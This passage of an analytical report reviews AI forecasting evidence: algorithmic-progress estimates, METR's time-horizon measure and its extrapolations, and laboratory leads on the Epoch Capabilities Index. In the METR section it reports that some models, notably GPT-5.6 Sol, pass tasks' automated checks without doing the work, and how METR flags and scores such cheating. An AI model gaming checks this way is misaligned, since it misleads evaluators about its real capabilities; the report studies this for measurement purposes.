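| Mertens and colleagues | Compute for a fixed MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | – |
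| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Compute for a fixed capability, among leading models | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Least compute that reaches a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether they measure average or catch-up progress, as Mertens and colleagues show within a single dataset. In their data, shared progress is about 3.5-fold a year. But the compute of the smallest model able to pass a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. Even averaged over the whole period of the data, those are falls of about 5-fold and 40-fold a year. The record for the smallest model improves faster than the average model because it reflects only the most efficient developer and that developer's most efficient model.

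Studies also cover different stages of training. The 2024 regression covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, laboratories have made large gains from later stages, especially from training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an estimate that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Scher's data include such models but mostly count only their pre-training compute. He thinks the later stages used less than a tenth as much in most cases. Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer, so some of the computation apparently saved in training has shifted to when the model is used.

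Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. This saving belongs in a catch-up estimate because followers benefit from it, but a laboratory at the frontier has no better model to learn from. Yet when Ho, Denain and colleagues put known distilled models back into their data, their estimate changed only from six to five. Either distillation matters less than people think, or many of the other models were also distilled and their developers didn't say so.

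Newer models may also be better at tests than at other work, because developers train them with popular benchmarks in mind. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked this by estimating capability separately from benchmarks on which laboratories publish their own scores and from benchmarks they ignore. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that laboratories report. This difference could easily be chance, but with k at 0.168 it is equivalent to a doubling of compute.

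Many leading laboratories no longer publish compute figures for their models, so comparisons between them often depend on outside estimates. According to such estimates, GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply an implausible gain of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year.

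Prices offer another way to estimate algorithmic progress that doesn't require knowing the training compute. *The Price of Progress*, also by Gundlach and colleagues, finds that the price of a given benchmark performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.3-fold of this, and lower profit margins may account for some of the rest. Competition leaves less margin to cut on open-weight models. For these, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a given performance on a graduate-level science test falls 3.2-fold a year after removing the hardware effect, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

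*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, puts this price figure beside the 2024 regression and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three figures nearly coincide, but they support one another less than their closeness suggests, because the price study measures the price of running a model and the regression measures the compute needed to train one. Some improvements reduce both, such as a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one. Others, such as long reasoning, make a model more capable for the same training compute but more expensive to run.

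Recent work also suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the skill. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable on six benchmarks with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the six, limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with even a threefold yearly gain in every skill, unless the improvement went mostly to models below the limit. They are more consistent with laboratories having put much of their effort into reasoning and mathematics.

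Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author says the estimate might change from one day to the next. An estimate of about threefold a year has the most independent support for pre-training at the frontier. When the later stages are included, a rate between 3 and 10 seems more likely. Scher's figures show how soon followers can do what the leader has done, so forecasters should not use them to predict when the leader will reach AGI.

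### Whether a yearly factor can be extrapolated

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), like 80,000 Hours, estimates yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying the growth factors for hardware, spending and algorithms. Its total is about tenfold a year. With hardware improving 1.5-fold and spending growing 2.5-fold, that implies a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, the total would be about 22-fold, and if they improved 60-fold, it would be 225-fold.

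Multiplying the factors assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate if spending stopped growing. If the gains depend on compute, they wouldn't. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a series of modern Transformers pulls ahead of LSTMs by another 63% each year, even if nobody invents anything. Suppose that AGI needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute measured this way. The two assumptions then give different waiting times:

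| Yearly growth in compute | Years needed if algorithms gain 63% a year regardless | Years needed if the gain comes from growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2-fold | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| None | 14 | Never |

Nobody can tell the two assumptions apart while compute grows at its past rate, and most of the data come from periods when it did. Their predictions diverge when compute growth slows, which 80,000 Hours expects around 2030.

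These estimates also depend on the baseline. Measured against an ordinary Transformer instead of an LSTM, the same series of models shows a twofold advantage from mixture of experts, which does not grow with compute. A forecaster who estimates the compute needed for AGI from how current Transformers scale has already counted the fact that they improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. Adding a historical rate of progress that includes the switch from LSTMs counts it again.

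This affects the verdict on Cotra, whose compute requirement assumed the methods of 2020, when Transformers were already in use. Even if all the smaller changes had come after 2020, Gundlach and colleagues' account would put the gains between 2020 and 2023 at no more than 3.7-fold from Chinchilla and 2.6-fold from everything else, or about 2.1-fold a year together. That is well above the 1.3-fold a year she expected but well below the threefold Alexander used to grade her. Gundlach and colleagues leave out better data and the later stages of training, which could make up the difference.

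Mertens and colleagues also expect that frontier progress may slow when growth in compute does. They attribute 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best recent model in their data, to compute. They probably overstate compute's share of the improvement, because their comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, the best model in their data for a period in which the much stronger GPT-4 also came out. The compute of their top models grows nearly 5,000-fold in about two years, while Epoch AI measured growth of four- to fivefold a year.

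Better data is the main reason to think that progress could continue without more compute. Epoch AI's newsletter compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but their designs do not look different enough to account for that. The author thinks most of the gain came from cleaner text, synthetic examples and material chosen for tasks developers care about. Capabilities also improved over the past year although training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if all progress comes from scale. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, and nobody has yet measured the effect of data at the scale of a frontier model.

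The answer matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. These forecasts depend on the returns to research effort, or how much efficiency rises when cumulative effort doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of improvement brings the next one sooner, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Published estimates of the returns lie on both sides of that threshold, and some of them assume threefold yearly progress. Assuming tenfold progress instead raises those estimates several times over. But if much of past progress came from larger training runs, gains from chips have been attributed to research, and the true returns are lower. The newsletter's author cannot say exactly how the two corrections balance, but now considers such an acceleration less likely, though still possible.

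## METR's time horizon and its extrapolation

Estimates of algorithmic progress show how much compute a developer needs to reach a given score, but not how much work a model can do. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, calculated by giving models tasks that skilled people have already done. The horizon is expressed in hours, which are easier to grasp than points on an index, and many forecasts now start from METR's chart of horizons against release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critique of how people read the chart, notes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the workforce.

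### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It combined three sets of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 16 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the times are professionals with about five years' experience on average, and they get the same instructions as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a test run.

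Each model attempts every task six times. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, describes the logistic curve it then fits to the results, which amounts to:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. It reaches 80% on tasks shorter than h by 1.39/β doublings.

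Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. That puts β at about 0.41, so each doubling of a task's length divides the model's odds of success by about 1.5. On the same curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of 18 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

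The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model works on them, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still reliably solve some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. A long task must be a single piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

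### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a new version of its task set, which grew from 170 to 228 tasks, and from 14 to 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The first three horizons in the table come from that release. The next three are later values from METR's data file, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists them.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
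|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | – |

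From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about 200-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. Published doubling times vary. Kwa and colleagues found about seven months for the period since 2019. METR said in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024, but Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), estimated about 185 days for 2024 and about 135 for 2025. METR's January 2026 table gave 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

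Modest differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. The time horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, 8 if it doubles every four months, and 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to a fifth and raised the 80% horizons slightly. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 14.5 hours to 12. A drop of a fifth is about a third of a doubling, so the correction would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by a few days.

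The choice of tasks matters more. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the old tasks and more than three and a half hours on the new ones.

For recent models, the best-supported doubling time is about four months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 97 days. The doubling time would be 144 days if Opus 4.6's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and 58 days if it were at the top. Seven months is well outside that range, although the calculation treats the Sonnet figure as exact. Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year then implies a doubling every 4.3 months. The rule was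 fitted to models METR had tested, so this check is only partly independent.

### How far away a month or a year of work is

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's time horizon. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings beyond it. The table gives the number of months from February 2026 to each threshold, and does the same at 80% reliability, starting from a horizon of 70 minutes.

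| Threshold | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work, 50% | 3.8 | 11 months (January 2027) | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (spring 2028) |
| One year of work, 50% | 7.4 | 22 months (November 2027) | 30 months (July 2028) | 52 months (May 2030) |
| One month of work, 80% | 7.2 | 21 months (November 2027) | 29 months (June 2028) | 50 months (April 2030) |
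| One year of work, 80% | 10.7 | 31 months (September 2028) | 43 months (September 2029) | 75 months (May 2032) |

The threshold affects the forecast date as much as the doubling time does. With a doubling time of four months, requiring a year of work instead of a month adds 14 months to the date. Keeping the one-month threshold but lengthening the doubling time to seven months adds 11. Requiring 80% reliability delays the date almost as much as requiring a year of work. The starting level matters less, but the interval for Opus 4.6 would still move every date in the four-month column up to nine months earlier or five months later.

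None of these thresholds is a test for AGI. A forecaster has to argue separately that an AI that can do a month-long software task can also do most other cognitive work, or can at least speed up the research needed to get there. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, puts growth at about tenfold a year and says this pace suggests AGI in about three years. It also says growth will probably slow, because laboratories have been rapidly shifting compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and they can't keep increasing its share once it takes up much of the budget.

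So far, extrapolation from the longer trend has been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The longer trend implied a little under 20 hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and in March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast had been much too conservative.

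Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon gives about 29 hours by early November 2026 if the horizon doubles every seven months, 57 hours if it doubles every four months and 100 hours if it doubles every 89 days. According to Naam, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd meant with 50% success, his estimate is closest to the seven-month projection. But he inferred the horizon from an index, and the relation between the two may not hold for tasks so much longer than those METR used.

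### Few long tasks and a ceiling at 16 hours

METR warns that the tasks behind this series can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, and the newest models solve most of METR's tasks. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, so a few lucky or unlucky results on the longest tasks could change its estimated horizon substantially. She added that METR had often guessed how long such tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

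Thin data was a problem even before the ceiling became apparent. *How to game the METR plot* objects that 14 tasks shaped much of the discussion of AI progress in 2025, and argues that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy on the benchmark. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks, with an interval from under two hours to over twenty. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) admits having no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

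The trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models alike raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to abler people, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the others.

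A doubling of the time horizon may also reflect more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This casts doubt on trends that include 2023 and 2024, when the leading models' horizons passed through the two-to-30-minute range. It does not explain the recent speed of growth, because the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 lies entirely above that range.

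Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. Some models pass a task's automated check without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, which people then review. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated enough that in June 2026 METR obtained three different horizons for it, depending on how METR scored the cheating. METR said the figures were not robust.

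A model's measured time horizon can depend heavily on how METR scores cheating. Suppose that in six attempts at a 16-hour task a model succeeds honestly three times, fails once and cheats twice. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if METR discards those attempts and 83% if cheating counts as success. If the model's success curve is as shallow as Opus 4.6's, discarding the two attempts instead of counting them as failures raises its 50% horizon from 16 hours to about 100.

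### Reliability and real work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects that a 50% success rate is a poor guide to what work people can hand over to AI. He is right about many jobs. A company that must check every result saves less time than the horizon suggests, and none if checking takes as long as doing the work. But in a forecast, the objection mainly changes the starting level. METR finds very similar trends in the time horizon at 50% and 80% success, so requiring more reliability delays the forecast date by a roughly fixed number of doublings.

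The two trends may not stay parallel. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80% horizon grew only 1.4-fold. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, which would more than make up for the slower growth, so the difference may have been noise.

The larger difficulty is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. They come with clear instructions and a result a program can check. The people whose times set the task lengths don't know the project beforehand, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. Someone who already knows the code could be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites. If the threshold is a month of that person's work, it could be as much as ten months on METR's scale, which adds more than a year at a four-month doubling time. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and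 much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In other fields, it found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Using data from inside the laboratories, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 is a delay of 20 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest.

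OpenAI's success rates point to a reason. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, its AI agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in the autumn. For tasks of four to eight hours the share rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through each pair of figures gives:

| Horizon on OpenAI's real tasks | March 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
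|---|---|---|
| 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

These values are rough, especially at 80%, because each curve has only two points. They suggest that the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's rate, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since OpenAI warns that staff may give agents different work as the models improve. If staff now give agents harder tasks of the same length, the figures understate progress.

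In November 2026, METR tried to address some of these problems with a new evaluation, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may be why coding ability has advanced further. AI that automates research would also have to choose research directions well, which is harder to score.

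### What happens if compute growth slows

All the dates in the extrapolation assume a constant doubling time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if laboratories could no longer increase their compute as fast. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The second equation describes how research improves algorithms. More experiments speed up this improvement, to a degree set by λ. The β here is unrelated to METR's slope. If it is positive, improvements get harder to find as A rises.

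When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the second equation settles into a balance in which algorithms improve at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of the total. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that F is a power law, and everything reduces to one line:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

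They estimate γ, the response of the horizon to effective compute, at 0.454, so doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. If compute growth halves, the horizon's growth also halves, because slower compute growth also slows the discovery of better algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and within Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The algorithms stay the same within a family, so under a power law the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. It roughly did, with about the same slope in both families, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider two families decisive. They also estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the direct tests of the Llama models were less careful than METR's usual ones. The same data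 imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, close to the estimates for pre-training, but the interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% it arrives seven years later than if the trend continued. Delays are longer at higher thresholds because more of the growth needed to reach them is still to come when the slowdown begins. If the flattening within the two families is real, delays grow further, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

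Later results are ahead of the baseline. Starting from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, even a seven-month doubling time reaches a month of work in spring 2028, earlier than the 2029 date projected without a slowdown. The slowdown could therefore come too late to delay that milestone much. If the horizon doubles every four months until the start of 2028 and every eight months afterwards, a month of work at 50% success still arrives in May 2027. A year of work at 50% slips from July 2028 to early 2029, and a year at 80% by 20 months, from September 2029 to spring 2031.

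The faster doubling since 2024 is also a problem for the model, which assumes the horizon grows steadily. Either compute grew faster too, or something outside the model raised the horizon. The shift to reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, and if it is the cause, the horizon's growth could slow even while total compute keeps growing.

The second equation makes experimental compute the only input to research, so a million extra AI researchers would not improve algorithms any faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware. They also tried adding human researchers as an input. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, but they assumed that OpenAI's workforce would keep growing at its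 past rate and that AI would do none of the research.

Their figures allow a rough calculation for the case in which AI does research. They give research labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, and put λ/β at 0.95. Suppose a doubling of algorithmic efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The research they add would then produce about 0.64 (0.67 × 0.95) of the next doubling. Acceleration would need a value above 1, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down. But this assumes that better algorithms only add researchers of the same ability. If each researcher also becomes more capable, the value rises, and the horizon could grow faster even while compute growth slows.

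## The lead among the top laboratories on the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR tests only some models, and its tasks can't reliably measure the newest ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers many more. Epoch AI combines scores from over 50 benchmarks into one number for each of 168 models, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A forecaster can use the index to estimate how fast the best models improve and how far each laboratory trails the leader. But no score on the index corresponds to AGI, so the forecaster has to get a threshold for AGI from another source.

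### Seventeen record-setting models

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, that took the lead between then and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times. That figure counts changes between models, including the many times OpenAI broke its own record. The scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 also show 17 record-setting models after GPT-4, of which 12 are OpenAI's, three are Anthropic's and two are Google's. The lead passed from one company to another only nine times. Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI held it about 80% of the time, Anthropic for four months and Google for about six weeks. OpenAI's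 longest run in that period lasted seven months, from o3 in April 2025 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November.

### The rate and the break in 2024

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The best score among models that don't reason at length rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, trying thousands of dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, with growth of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. The 90% interval runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. In 2,000 resampled versions of the data, the bent line beat a single straight line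 80 to 90% of the time, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve. The evidence for faster growth is fairly good, but the date of the change is uncertain.

April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning models came out, which seems to rule them out as the cause, but the method may have put the bend too early. It requires the lines before and after the bend to meet. The September 2026 analysis fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and it shows a jump. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for the others at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. A method that requires the lines to meet can't represent this jump and may have approximated it by placing the bend early.

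The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16.5 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That rate includes a one-off jump, which forecasters should not extrapolate, so 14 points a year is the better guide to later progress.

The rate has held since. The reasoning trend, fitted to records up to June 2026, projected a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra then, and Epoch AI scored it at 167. So released models show no clear sign of a second acceleration. The same trend projects a score of about 170 for the start of 2027, with an interval from 166 to 176.

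### From points to months

At 14 points a year, the best score rises one point in 26 days and two points in 52 days, or about seven weeks. A typical record therefore lasts only as long as the best score takes to rise two points.

A score can also move by up to about two points without any change in the model. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new benchmark results for one model can shift the others. Between the July and September analyses, the score of Meta's Muse Spark fell from 154.6 to 152.6. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro changed places twice. When Fable 5 came out in June, ProPakistani reported that it led by 161 to 160. In Epoch AI's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.3 to 161.0, and in September Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record, however small, and notes that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically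 significant increases.

The next table gives each leading American laboratory's best score in the September analysis, whose data end in mid-August. The last column shows the lag, which is the time between the first model from any laboratory to reach that score and the laboratory's own model.

| Laboratory | Best model | Score (90% interval) | Points behind | Gap in time at 14 points a year | Lag measured directly |
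|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 0.8 | 3 weeks | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | 5.4 | 4.6 months | 5.3 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | 6.3 | 5.4 months | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 7.3 | 6.3 months | 6.0 months |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively level, and the other three were about half a year behind. The top two scores differ by 0.8, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Part of that uncertainty is probably common to both models, since the intervals widen as scores move away from the fixed value of 150 for GPT-5. The gap may therefore be less uncertain than either score, but it is still too small to show that either laboratory was ahead.

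Both ways of calculating the lag have weaknesses. Dividing by 14 assumes steady growth, but records come in jumps. These jumps also make the direct measure sensitive to tiny differences in score. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scored 155.07, just under the 155.16 of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. If GPT-5.2 Pro had scored a tenth of a point higher, Meta's lag would have been 7.8 months instead of 6.0.

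Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would equal almost seven months. The two lags may differ because the best score had just risen unusually fast, gaining 11.4 points between October 2025 and April 2026, a rate of 21 a year.

A change in the rate also changes what a given lag looks like:

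| Yearly growth of the best score | Gap if the lag stays at four months | Lag if the gap stays at five points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2 points | 10 months |
| 14 points | 4.7 points | 4.3 months |
| 28 points | 9.3 points | 2.1 months |

If a follower had stayed four months behind the leader as progress sped up in 2024, the gap between them would have more than doubled, from 2 points to almost 5. If AI systems doing AI research doubled the leader's pace again, and followers still copied each advance four months later, the gap would grow to about 9 points. The lag in months would not show this growth, so the gap in points is a better measure of how much more the leader can do.

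### What release dates leave out

All these figures use models' public release dates. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Using the December date instead would cut o1's 98-day lead to three days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the lead in March 2025, would never have led. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, so the December version might have scored lower than 147. Even so, outsiders spent those months comparing rival models with one that OpenAI had already surpassed.

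More recently, Epoch AI's July data listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without a score, though the model may have had a large effect on security work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used the model to find and fix software bugs before its public release. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before Mythos. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that outsiders could not independently evaluate a later model, Claude Mythos 5, because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

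If a laboratory improves by 14 points a year and releases its models after a four-month delay, its best internal model is about 4.7 points ahead of its best public one. That is more than most gaps between the top two laboratories. When delays differ between laboratories, the public ranking can also differ from the internal one. Suppose laboratory A holds its models for five months before release and laboratory B for one, and B's best public model is two points ahead of A's. If both improve by 14 points a year, A's best internal model is about 2.7 points ahead of B's.

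If laboratories release their models after a constant delay, a forecast based on public models will be late by the length of that delay, but its growth rate will be correct. If the delay changes, the growth rate will be wrong too. Suppose a laboratory's internal models improve by a steady 14 points a year, and its delay lengthens from two months to five over one year. Its public models will gain only 10.5 points that year, equal to nine months of progress, and outsiders will see a slowdown that isn't happening. If the delay shortened instead, progress would appear to speed up when it hadn't.

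Laboratories also choose which models to release. Every Gemini model in the September analysis that Google released after February 2026 belongs to its Flash line of smaller models. Google's gap of 5.4 points is therefore between its small models and Anthropic's and OpenAI's largest, and may reflect Google's product plans more than its research.

Safeguards can also affect scores. Anthropic's safety system blocks some requests to Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that an evaluator can count a blocked task as a failure or let the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it instead. In tests before the launch, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index. If Opus 4.8 solved half of those, the choice between the two rules would shift Fable 5's average by four percentage points.

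The ranking of the top models also depends on the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on the ECI, 4.5 points above Fable 5, which is almost four months of progress at the usual rate, but that comparison leaves out Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) puts Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its own index, at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost per task. On an earlier version of that index, Astra came fourth with 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Claude Opus 5 and the original Fable 5, according to an OpenAI table that noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces.

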